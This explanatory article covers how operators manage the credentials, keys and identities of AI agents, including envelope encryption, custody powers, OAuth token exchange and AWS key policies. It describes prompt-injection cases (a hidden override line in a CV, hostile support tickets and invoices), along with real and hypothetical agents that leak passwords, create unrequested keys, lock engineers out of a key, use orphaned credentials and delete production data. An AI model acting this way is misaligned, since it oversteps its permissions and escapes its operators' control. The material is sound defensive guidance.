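# Who Holds the Keys When AI Agents Manage Credentials and Encryption

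## What it means to hold a key

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists jobs that businesses may give to agents, including managing calendars, analysing security data and acting on it, and developing and deploying software. Most of this work requires a login, and much of it involves encrypted data. The agent therefore needs secrets, which are values such as passwords and cryptographic keys that give power to whoever has them. The agent's operator, the company or person that runs it and answers for it, must decide which secrets the agent may use, and what people can still do if the agent breaks down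 or follows the wrong instructions.

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's general guide to the subject, compares a cryptographic key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no protection against a thief who knows the combination. The comparison fits loss less well than theft, because a locksmith can drill open a safe if everyone forgets the combination, but nobody can recover well-encrypted data without the key.

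### Credentials, decryption keys and signing keys

Theft and loss do different damage depending on what the secret is for.

A credential proves identity or permission to a system. Credentials include passwords, API keys (long strings that a program presents when it asks another program for a service), and tokens, which a server issues for stated permissions and usually for a limited time. A thief with a credential can do whatever its owner could do with it, until it expires or someone cancels it. Losing one is mostly a nuisance, because the owner is locked out only until a replacement arrives. Barker and Barker see no need to back up a password used only to log in to an account, if the owner can replace it quickly.

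A decryption key is needed to read encrypted data. A thief who has it can read everything encrypted under it, past and future, and can encrypt false data and pass it off as genuine. Replacing the key protects only new data, since the thief may already have copied the old files. Losing every copy of the key is even worse for the owner, because the data is then lost too. The NIST draft therefore calls for keeping the key available for as long as anyone may need to decrypt something with it, first in backup storage and then in an archive.

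A signing key is a private key that proves who issued a message, token or certificate. Someone who steals it can forge new signatures and cast doubt on old ones. If a key leaks on day 15, a recipient who can show that a signed message arrived on day 1 still has some reason to trust it, and much more than a recipient who can't show when it arrived. Losing a signing key usually does little harm, because the owner can make a new key and tell everyone how to check its signatures, and the old signatures can still be checked. Barker and Barker generally advise against backing up signing keys, because a spare copy lets the owner deny having signed. They make an exception for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for other people's keys, because so many parties would have to learn of a replacement.

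The advice for decryption keys is close to the opposite of the advice for signing keys, so an operator who applies one backup rule to all of an agent's secrets will get some of them wrong. The right rule depends on how a secret is used, whatever it is called. For example, if software derives an encryption key from a password, the password is in effect a decryption key, and the NIST draft says to back it up and archive it.

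### Envelope encryption

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like noise without the key. Symmetric encryption is fast, but it uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so everyone who needs the data needs that key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only someone with the private key can decrypt, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The holder of the private key can also use it to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

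Neither method is convenient alone for a large database. Many systems instead use envelope encryption, which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes in its documentation. It works as follows:

1. The software generates a random data key and encrypts the data with it: ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, data).
2. It encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key: wrapped key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key).
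3. It stores the ciphertext and the wrapped key side by side, and erases the plain data key.
4. To read the data later, it uses the wrapping key to recover the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the data.

The wrapped key doesn't need to be hidden, because it is useless by itself. To change the wrapping key, the company re-encrypts a few short data keys, not the terabytes of data. The wrapping key can be symmetric or half of a public-key pair, and another key can wrap it. In a worked example from Barker and Barker, an organisation's private key unwraps an application's key, which unwraps a data key, which decrypts the data. Because the chain has to end somewhere, the key at the top, called the root key, must stay unencrypted. Under the NIST draft, it is kept offline unless the storage system itself protects it, for instance in a safe that takes two people to open.

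Whoever controls the wrapping key therefore controls the data. Someone who has the whole database and every wrapped data key still cannot read the data without access to the wrapping key. Deleting the wrapping key makes the data permanently unreadable, even if the database is intact. Because of this danger, AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deletion, during which the key does not work but an administrator can still cancel the deletion. AWS suggests that administrators who are unsure about deleting a key disable it instead, which is reversible.

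Damage of this kind can stay hidden for a while. A program that already has a data key in memory keeps working normally until it next needs to unwrap one. With a public-key pair the delay can be longer, because people who downloaded the public key can keep encrypting after the private key is gone, with no warning that nobody can decrypt the results.

### Where the keys are

Organisations mostly keep secrets in one of two kinds of service. A secrets manager stores secrets, releases them under access rules and logs each release. A program that receives a password this way can then copy it anywhere. A key management service encrypts, decrypts or signs on request and does not release the key. It usually relies on hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold keys and do the calculations inside. The root keys in AWS's service never leave these modules unencrypted, so a program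 can use one only by calling the service.

An agent that calls a key management service cannot extract the wrapping key. This is a real gain but easy to overrate, because the agent can still ask the service to unwrap a data key and then use that key to read the data. As long as the agent has permission to use the wrapping key, it can read whatever that key protects.

### The five powers of custody

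"Who has the key?" is therefore too blunt a question. Custody consists of five powers over a secret:

- to use it, by logging in, decrypting or signing with it
- to copy it
- to recover it, or get working access back, after a loss
- to cancel it, so that it stops working
- to decide who may do any of these things.

Different parties can hold different powers over a key, and in ordinary cloud systems they do. AWS's *Default key policy* describes the access rules that the AWS web console proposes for a new key. These rules let "key users" encrypt and decrypt with the key. "Key administrators" can disable the key, schedule its deletion and change the rules, but cannot encrypt or decrypt with it. However, anyone who can change a key's access rules can generally gain the power to use it, and the same document warns that administrators can give themselves that permission.

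Being able to copy a key is also different from being able to recover what it protects. AWS lets customers supply their own key material, but a company that keeps the original in a safe will still lose access to its encrypted data if someone deletes the symmetric key inside the service. AWS ties each ciphertext to the particular key entry that made it, so a new entry with identical material cannot decrypt the old data. By contrast, a customer who loses an API key can regain access if the payment company can issue a new one, even if nobody kept a copy of the old key.

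A company can also lose power over a key by accident. If the key's rules name only one user and someone deletes that user, the key becomes what AWS calls "unmanageable", and the company has to ask AWS support for help. The default rules guard against this by also giving the company's account access to the key.

None of the five powers requires a person to see the key. Barker and Barker recommend preventing people from viewing secret keys in plain form. They also write that where a device or process owns a key, a "human sponsor" is responsible for managing it, including generating and replacing it when necessary. These recommendations are compatible because the sponsor doesn't need to know the key's value to control it.

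Take a company of 40 people, with two engineers and a finance manager. Its operations agent manages the customer database, the backups, the certificates that prove to browsers that the company's website is genuine, and the API key the company uses to charge customers through a payment provider. The engineers put the database's wrapping key in a key management service and the API key in a secrets manager. One night the backup job failed, and the agent wrote a new one that encrypts every backup under a key the agent generated itself and saved in a file on its own server. Nobody had asked it to encrypt the backups or noticed that it was doing so.

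| Secret | Use | Copy | Recover | Cancel | Decide who may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database wrapping key (decryption key) | Agent | Nobody | Engineers, until a deletion takes effect | Engineers | Engineers |
| Backup key (decryption key) | Agent | Agent | Nobody | Agent | Agent |
| Private key of the web certificate (signing key) | Web server | Agent, engineers | Agent or engineers, by making a new pair | Engineers, through the certificate authority | Engineers |
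| Payment API key (credential) | Agent | Agent | Finance manager, by ordering a new key | Finance manager, through the payment provider | Engineers |

The second row describes the position in practice. The engineers officially run the agent's server and could copy the key file this afternoon, but they don't know it exists. If they rebuild the server next month, they will delete the key, and every backup made since that night will become unreadable. Until then, the backups will run on time and report success.

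The payment key carries a different risk, because the agent can read it and therefore leak it. But the finance manager can cancel the key within minutes of hearing about a leak, and the company can keep trading with a new one.

### How an agent differs from a script

Companies gave secrets to software long before agents existed. Few people worry about a backup script that holds a key, because an engineer can read the script and list every secret it will touch. No one can make such a list for an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, explains that programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can decide its steps as it runs, depending on the task and on what it reads. Those steps can surprise the agent's owner. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*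 (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the PC instead, and leaked live passwords.

This undermines the usual remedy, least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to apply it when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to issue, update and revoke keys for agents.

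An outsider can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, document or message that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

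David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train models to prioritize their operator's instructions, mark outside text as data and screen for known tricks, all of which make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks these measures may never remove the risk, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf.

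Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may therefore be able to use its powers. If the operations agent in the example reads customers' support tickets while it can decrypt the database, a customer could write a ticket that gets it to reveal other customers' records. David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. Following this rule would prevent many of the uses people want agents for. He also trusts fixed limits on what the system can do more than attempts to keep bad text away from the model.

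Agents can also create secrets that nobody asked for, as the one in the example did. Generating a key takes one command, and encrypting a backup looks like good practice, so someone who skims the agent's work may well approve it. A ransomware attack in July 2026 left data encrypted under a key that nobody had saved, and a well-meaning agent could produce the same result. Some operators may even want an agent to be the only holder of a key. They could arrange this with an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that even the computer's administrator cannot read.

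### The question to ask of each secret

The operator's problem can now be put precisely: when does no human hold a power that someone will need?

Some empty cells in the table are harmless or even welcome. The company is safer because nobody can copy the database's wrapping key, and nobody needs to recover a lost API key if the provider will issue another. Which missing power matters most depends on the kind of secret. It is recovery for a decryption key and cancellation for a credential or signing key, because a thief will keep using a stolen one until someone cancels it. The power to decide matters for every kind of secret, since whoever holds it can usually restore the other powers while the key still exists.

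Holding a key has to mean that a particular person knows the key exists and can exercise their power over it when needed, without the agent's cooperation. An engineer who has permission to read a key file but has never heard of it does not hold the key. Who holds a key can also change without anyone editing an access rule, for example when an engineer resigns, someone deletes an old account, or the agent moves to a new server and leaves its files behind.

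## Giving the agent an identity of its own

An operator can cut off one agent, or find out what it did, only if systems can tell it apart from people and other programs. Many systems cannot, because the quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an existing credential. An employee gives the agent their own password, or an engineer pastes in an API key that other programs use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agents, warns against both practices and notes that security staff have been trying to stop them for decades.

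When an agent uses a person's login, it becomes hard to tell from the record which of them acted. Services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. If the finance manager in the example company lends the operations agent her login and the agent refunds the wrong customer, the payment provider's log will show that she did it. A shared API key leaves an even vaguer record, because it proves only that the caller had the key.

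An agent that shares a credential is also hard to stop. Suppose the website's checkout uses the same payment API key as the agent. If the agent starts issuing unwanted refunds, cancelling the key will stop it, but customers won't be able to pay until the engineers install a new one. Suspending the finance manager's account to stop the agent would also lock the manager out.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. An agent can also impersonate someone without being given a password. For example, a coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's own account, so it can open the developer's files and act in the developer's name.

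### Which standard does which job

No single standard gives an agent a complete identity. Several older standards each provide part of one, and most proposals for agents combine them.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for proving which program is running, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Each program gets a name written as an address, such as spiffe://company.example/operations-agent. When the program starts, SPIRE checks facts about it and its machine against rules the engineers have set. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token for that name and renews it automatically, so the engineers don't need to store an initial password for the agent. The method works because the operator controls the machines and can check them. South points out that another company can't check those machines, so a SPIFFE identity is much harder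 to use outside the organisation that issued it.

OAuth 2.0 grants limited access without sharing a password. When a person delegates to an agent, it works as follows:

1. The agent sends the person to an authorization server, a service that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The person logs in there and approves or refuses.
3. The server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity.
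4. The server issues an access token for the approved permissions, and the agent presents the token to the service it wants to use.

The person's password never reaches the agent. An agent that works for the company as a whole, such as one that runs nightly backups, can request a token under its own identity without involving a person. OAuth 2.1 combines the core of OAuth 2.0 with later security advice in one document. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds a token that identifies the logged-in user to the receiving program.

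Token exchange, an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another. The new token can carry fewer permissions, work at a different service, and record that one party is acting for another.

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) creates, changes and removes accounts. Companies use it to give a new employee accounts in many services at once, and to close them all when the employee leaves. South describes a draft extension that adds a record type for agents, which lists each agent's owners and group memberships. Removing the account matters because cancelling a token may leave the agent registered, and a registered agent may be able to get another token.

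The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, had no authentication in its first version. It now uses OAuth 2.1, but only between the agent's software and the server that offers the tool. If that server then has to log in to GitHub or a sales database, its developers usually have to build the connection themselves. They may be tempted to pass the agent's token along, but *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, advises against this because it makes theft easier. The tool server should instead exchange the token for one meant for the next service.

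MCP also adopted a registration method that lets any program sign itself up and receive credentials. South considers this a high risk for companies because nothing connects the program to a person or organisation responsible for it. One proposed alternative has the program's developer publish a description of it at a web address they control, where the server can check it.

### A manager, an agent and a second agent

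Suppose a customer complains of being charged twice, and the finance manager asks the operations agent to sort it out. The operations agent asks another program, the invoice agent, to search the old invoices. If each agent presented a token that named only the finance manager, the log would again show only her. South recommends tokens that name both parties. The subject field, "sub", names the person whose authority is in use, and the actor field, "act", names the agent using it.

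| Who has the token | Subject (sub) | Actor (act) | Permissions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | finance-manager | None | Read invoices, issue refunds, change bank details | 17:00 |
| Operations agent | finance-manager | operations-agent | Read invoices, issue refunds | 10:15 |
| Invoice agent | finance-manager | invoice-agent, with operations-agent nested inside | Read invoices | 10:10 |

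To get the token in the last row, the operations agent sends the authorization server its own token, proof of the invoice agent's identity, and a request for permission to read invoices. The server checks all three and issues a token with these contents:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "billing-service",
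  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

(A real token gives the expiry time as a number of seconds.) The "aud" field limits the token to the billing service. The outer actor is the agent now at work, and the inner one is the agent that delegated to it.

Permissions must shrink or stay the same at every step. If P₀ is the set of the manager's permissions, P₁ the operations agent's and P₂ the invoice agent's, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. Expiry times should follow the same rule. If the invoice agent follows a prompt injection in an old invoice and tries to send money somewhere, the billing service will reject the request because the agent's token does not include refunds, even though the manager and the operations agent could both issue refunds.

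RFC 8693 does not guarantee that permissions shrink this way. The authorization server decides which permissions to grant, so the engineers have to set a rule that rejects any request for more than the incoming token allows. They can test the rule by requesting extra permissions. The standard also tells services to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The billing service therefore cannot rely on the nested entry to block requests that came through the operations agent. Simple permission labels are also too crude for a limit such as "refunds up to $200", which needs a further OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests.

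Asking a central server at each step takes time, but it gives the operator one place to set rules and see who delegated what. Some newer token formats let an agent restrict a token without contacting anyone. In one of them, Macaroons, the issuer uses a secret key K to compute a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier), where HMAC is a function that produces a short code nobody can forge without the key. To add a restriction, an agent computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction) and passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one because it can't compute s₀ from s₁. The issuer knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. But the issuer may not know how many restricted copies exist, which makes them harder to cancel.

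All this makes a proper log possible. Kasselman and colleagues would require each entry to include the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, and a number that links related requests. Entries would also include any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any later cancellation and its cause. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a field called "client_id", while South describes putting it in "act" or "azp". Engineers should check which fields their own systems use before relying on such a log, because a search of only one field could miss some agents.

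### How much a short lifetime helps

A token that expires in minutes limits what a thief can do with it. Suppose a credential is valid for a time T and a thief steals it at a random moment, t, during that time. The thief can then use it for T − t, which on average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

A stolen 90-day key stays usable for an average of 45 days after the theft. That is 8,640 times as long as a stolen 15-minute token, which stays usable for an average of 7.5 minutes.

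The calculation assumes a single theft that nobody notices. A thief who stays inside the agent's server can take each new token as it arrives, so the short lifetime helps very little. The agent also needs a credential to request tokens. If that credential is a year-old password in a configuration file, the thief will steal the password instead, so Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to identify itself with a short-lived credential, such as one from SPIFFE. Other methods bind a token to a private key, which makes a copy of the token useless without the key.

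An agent, or a thief's program, that sends ten requests a second would still send 4,500 in 7.5 minutes. South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, as well as its lifetime. Losing a token that allows one refund would do much less damage than losing one that allows unlimited refunds until it expires.

The ratio understates the benefit when credentials leak through logs and configuration files. According to the NIST post, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected there. Someone who finds yesterday's log may find a key that still works, but a 15-minute token in the same log will have expired.

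The drawback is that the agent depends on the authorization server to issue its tokens. An agent that works around the clock needs 8,640 tokens over 90 days, and it will stop if the server is down for more than 15 minutes. That is usually a good trade-off for an agent that answers support tickets, but engineers need another way to give access to the agent that restores the authorization server after a crash.

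### Drafts for agents and NIST's project

SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, SCIM and token exchange are all in use today, but almost everything written specifically for agents is still a draft. Even OAuth 2.1, which MCP already relies on, is unfinished. *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, a list of the IETF OAuth group's documents, includes the fifteenth revision of the OAuth 2.1 draft, dated 2 March 2026.

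The proposal from Kasselman and colleagues is the most prominent of the IETF drafts on agents. Its six authors come from six companies, among them OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The draft defines no new protocol and treats an agent as one more program that needs exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for running programs, has adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. The July 2026 version leaves some difficult matters open, including how a task in plain language becomes a list of permissions, and its security section mostly refers readers to the standards it builds on. API Evangelist's *WIMSE*, an overview from about August 2026, found that none of the group's documents had yet become a published standard.

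At an OAuth group meeting in June 2026, George Fletcher, who also contributed to the OpenID Foundation paper, counted 32 drafts about agents from the previous six months, seven of them on delegation. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), he argued that agents need something more capable than the subject and actor fields, and other participants complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. Two later drafts are individual submissions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines existing extensions to handle consent and longer chains of delegation, while Kumar (2026) specifies how to shrink permissions through token exchange. The OAuth group's own work programme, in IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol*, covers delegation to automated agents, including across organisations.

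The OpenID Foundation paper, also not a standard, sets out an agenda and describes proposals such as OpenID Connect for Agents, which would define common fields for an agent's identity and capabilities. The foundation's community group on AI identity has also advised NIST on threats to agents, in the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An operator who builds on the established standards now will probably have to change the details later, but not start again.

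NIST may eventually show how these standards work together. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to test existing identity standards on agents and publish a practical guide. The candidates include all the standards described above, plus a NIST-backed method for detailed access rules. The project would cover agents inside organisations, where the operator can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, so it would not help a company decide whether to let a customer's shopping agent log in.

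Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk on 10 November by one of the paper's authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as a future step. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The paper's question about how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys therefore has no official answer yet.

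### Where identity stops helping

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and judged only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work ready for use with agents, and only for proving identity. They rated OAuth 2.0 as a partial answer because it handles one step of delegation well but not a long chain. A token can list any number of actors, but the list is only as reliable as the servers that wrote it. When an agent at one company delegates to an agent at another, the service at the end of the chain has to trust both companies' authorization servers, and no widely deployed standard lets it verify the whole chain.

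Delegation chains are one of five gaps the survey names. The others are checking whether an action matches what someone intended, making sure that an agent's identity still corresponds to what is running, making governance more transparent and better enforced, and keeping the system workable over time. The identity problem is easy to miss because an engineer can rewrite an agent's instructions or swap its model without changing its name or certificate, and an operator can run a thousand copies under one name. A careful operator would give each running copy its own entry in the logs and record which model and instructions it was using.

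South describes two more gaps that many companies will meet early. An agent in a group chat may serve ten people with different permissions, and no popular protocol supports that. If it answers everyone using the finance manager's access, it may show the whole group information that only she should see. Other agents work by clicking through websites in a browser where a person has already logged in. The website can identify only the person, even if the operator has carefully set up the agent's own identity.

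A delegated agent may also carry on working after the agent above it has changed its plan, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on agents' permissions (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). If the customer withdraws the complaint at 10:02, the invoice agent can still read invoices until 10:10 unless someone stops it. Zhou and Zhang also insist that permission to do one thing does not imply permission to do the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to anyone.

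The most serious limit is that an agent can be manipulated even when every part works. A prompt injection in a support ticket could get the operations agent to send a customer a refund that nobody at the company wanted. SPIRE would confirm that the genuine agent is running, the token would be valid and include refunds, and the log would correctly name the finance manager and the operations agent. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance for companies that use agents, describes the same danger with compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log.

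Even in this case, the log lets the engineers stop one agent without stopping the checkout, find its other refunds, and show that the finance manager did not make them herself. But they need another source, such as the accounts or a complaint, to learn that something went wrong.

Asking a person before each risky action can close part of the gap. Kasselman and colleagues say that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window should not count as authorization by itself. The authorization server should ask the manager directly, for instance through an app on her phone, and issue the permission only if she agrees. This works for a few important decisions a day but fails if the agent asks constantly. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests within seconds. The NIST post compares the result to an attack in which criminals flood someone with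 login prompts until the person approves one to make the prompts stop.

Another approach is to record what the person asked for. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a statement of the task and then signs the particular purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent may itself approve the purchase if it meets the conditions in the original statement exactly. This works well for conditions that software can check, such as a maximum price, but less well for a task like "sort out this customer's complaint", which could reasonably end in a refund, an apology or neither.

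An agent may also act under an identity that nobody gave it. The NIST post warns that even an agent with strict limits may find orphaned credentials, left behind by old projects or former employees, and use them to gain more access. The agent's actions would then appear in the log under the credential's old owner, and cancelling the agent's own token would not end that access.

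## Finding and limiting the secrets an agent can reach

An orphaned credential is dangerous because nobody considered it when deciding what the agent may do. Before engineers set permissions, they need a list of every secret the agent could reach. That list includes more than the credentials they gave the agent, because one secret often gives access to a place where people keep others.

### Taking an inventory

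The procedure is short:

1. List every credential the agent has.
2. Find out what each one opens, and add every secret the agent could read there.
3. Do the same with the secrets just added, and continue until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let S₀ be the starting list and R(S) the set of secrets that someone holding S can read. Each round computes Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ R(Sₙ), and the engineers stop when Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. This always happens eventually because a company has a finite number of secrets, but the final list may contain most of them.

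The engineers in the example company gave their operations agent two credentials. One is a token that proves its identity to the database and the key management service, and the other is a password for the secrets manager.

| Round | What the engineers look through | New secrets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The credentials they gave the agent | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | The secrets manager | 6: payment API key, private key of the web certificate, domain registrar token, newsletter key, social media password, backup account login | 8 |
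| 2 | The backup account | 4: payroll password, text-message key, a former colleague's support login, an old payment API key | 12 |
| 3 | The services those four open | 0 | 12 |

The backup account contains an old copy of a server's disk, with four passwords and keys in its configuration files, including a payment key that the company replaced but never cancelled. The account looked harmless because the agent only needs to put files there, but the agent can read the payroll password, which nobody meant to give it. So can anyone who takes control of the agent through a prompt injection.

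The list still lacks a thirteenth secret, the key that the agent made for the backups. The key is in a file on the agent's own server, and the engineers can't find it by tracing logins. They should therefore also search that server for anything that looks like a secret and add what they find to the starting list. The backup key is the only secret on the list whose loss would destroy data, so they should leave the file as it is until they have a second copy.

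A search like this can turn up many secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a research summary from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examines 6,943 machines that attackers had compromised through infected software packages. The machines contained 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, which are easy to forget because nobody sits at them. GitGuardian also found that about 28% of leaks occurred entirely outside code, in places such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while fixing something urgent. If the agent can read the company's chat, support tickets or transcripts of its own earlier sessions, the engineers need to search those too.

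The agent can use the database's wrapping key without seeing it, so the inventory needs a second list for keys the agent can use but not read. Some credentials can also be used to obtain others. Someone who controls the company's domain name can redirect its email, including password-reset messages, so the registrar token in the table may be worth more than the rest of the store.

For each entry, the engineers should record who is responsible for it and what it permits in practice, which may be much more than its intended purpose requires. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to list every agent in production, with its credentials, permissions and tools, starting with the most important agents if listing them all is too much work. Repeating the review regularly, as the firm also recommends, helps catch secrets added since the last inventory, such as a password someone saved in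 a shared folder.

### Separating the permissions

The agent doesn't need most of the secrets the engineers found, and the quickest improvement is to move those out of its reach. For the rest, "access" is too broad a permission because it combines separate rights: using a key, reading a secret, replacing it, deleting it, and changing who may do these things. Few jobs need more than one or two of these rights.

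| Job | Use a key | Read a secret | Replace a secret | Delete | Change access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer support tickets | To decrypt customer records | No | No | No | No |
| Run nightly backups | To encrypt only | No | No | No | No |
| Issue refunds | No | Payment API key | No | No | No |
| Renew the web certificate | No | No | Certificate's private key | No | No |
| Find unused secrets | No | No, names and dates are enough | No | No, an engineer does it | No |

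Ready-made roles often include rights that a job doesn't need. An AWS "key user" can decrypt as well as encrypt, but a backup job only needs to generate new data keys, which AWS allows through a separate permission. An agent with only that permission can encrypt tonight's backup but cannot decrypt last year's, which may contain records that customers have since asked the company to delete.

Permission to replace a secret also needs some care. Replacing a password does little harm if the new one works, but overwriting a decryption key deletes it unless the store keeps the old version.

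For the operations agent, the policy might read like this in plain words:

> The operations agent may decrypt customer records with the database key. It may request new data keys under the backup key, but may not decrypt with that key. It may add files to the backup account, but may not open, change or delete existing files. It may read the payment API key and no other stored secret. It may save a new private key for the web certificate without reading the current one. It may not disable or delete any key or secret, or change anyone's access, even if another rule would allow it. It may not do anything this policy does not mention. Only the two engineers may change this policy. If either schedules a key for deletion, the wait is 30 days and the other receives an alert. When a system refuses a request, the agent stops and tells the engineer on duty.

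This assumes that the engineers have moved the backups to a key in the key management service, and that the agent now reaches the backup account under its own identity, without the shared login. If they run the inventory again, the agent's two credentials lead to one more secret, the payment API key, so the total falls from 12 to 3. (The agent will also know each new certificate key when it makes one.)

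Software can enforce every line of the policy except the last, which is an instruction to a language model. The agent will probably follow that instruction most of the time, but the other lines have to be strict enough for when it doesn't.

### How an agent could lock people out of a key

The right to change access rules deserves the most caution, because whoever has it can grant themselves all the other rights. Suppose an agent has this right for the database's wrapping key, and someone asks it to tidy up old permissions. The agent sees that its own account is the only one that used the key this month and writes a new policy that names only itself. The engineers can no longer manage the key, and every other program that needs to decrypt the database stops working.

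AWS's safeguard against lockouts would not prevent this one. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, the service rejects a new policy unless it allows the caller to change the policy again. Here the caller is the agent, which has kept that right, so the policy passes. The check does not require that a person can still manage the key. A caller can also skip the check by adding one parameter to the request.

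Deleting a misbehaving agent's account right away would make things worse, because the key would become unmanageable and only AWS support could help. An engineer who administers the company's AWS account can probably take over the agent's account while it still exists and restore the old policy.

AWS offers several protections, and they work at different points:

- Engineers can forbid the agent to change key policies. They should attach the ban to the agent's own account, because AWS applies such a ban whatever the key's policy says. The ban should also cover grants, which are another way to hand out access, as well as tags and aliases, since access rules can depend on those.
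- A company can forbid everyone to skip the lockout check, using a condition that AWS provides for this purpose.
- Engineers can keep the default rule that gives the company's AWS account access to the key. AWS recommends this as a precaution for exceptional circumstances, because nobody can delete the account's root user while the account exists.

Only the ban would have stopped the agent in the example. The agent could have written its new policy without skipping the check, and the new policy could have left out the root user.

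Keys that software creates need a closer look because their default policy leaves access to the account's general permissions. Unlike the default policy for keys created on the AWS website, it doesn't name separate administrators and users. If the general permissions are broad, an agent may have full control of every key it makes, even if nobody decided that it should.

### What a deletion delay can catch

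AWS waits 30 days before deleting a key unless the caller picks a shorter period, and an agent trying to finish a cleanup could pick 7 days. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, a company can restrict which periods callers may choose, so it can require the full 30 days. It can also remove key administrators' permission to delete keys.

AWS can raise an alarm if anyone tries to use a key during the waiting period before its deletion. This works well for a key in daily use. But if people need a key only once every d days, and someone schedules its deletion at a random moment, the chance that anyone tries to use it during a wait of w days is w/d, where w is at most d. For a key that engineers use only in a quarterly test of old backups, the chance is about 8% with a 7-day wait and 33% with a 30-day wait, so the key would probably be deleted without triggering the alarm. AWS also records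 when someone schedules a deletion, and an alert on that entry works even if no one tries to use the key.

AWS keeps no count of what a key has encrypted, so before the wait ends, the engineers have to work out from past use how much data they would lose.

There are also ways around the delay. If a company supplied its own key material, an administrator can delete the material separately, and the company can restore it only if it kept a copy. Closing the AWS account makes every key in it inaccessible. The agent's policy should forbid both actions.

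### PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent found a powerful token and used it to delete the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company that had no delay before deletions took effect. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on Saturday 25 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the deletion happened the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date.

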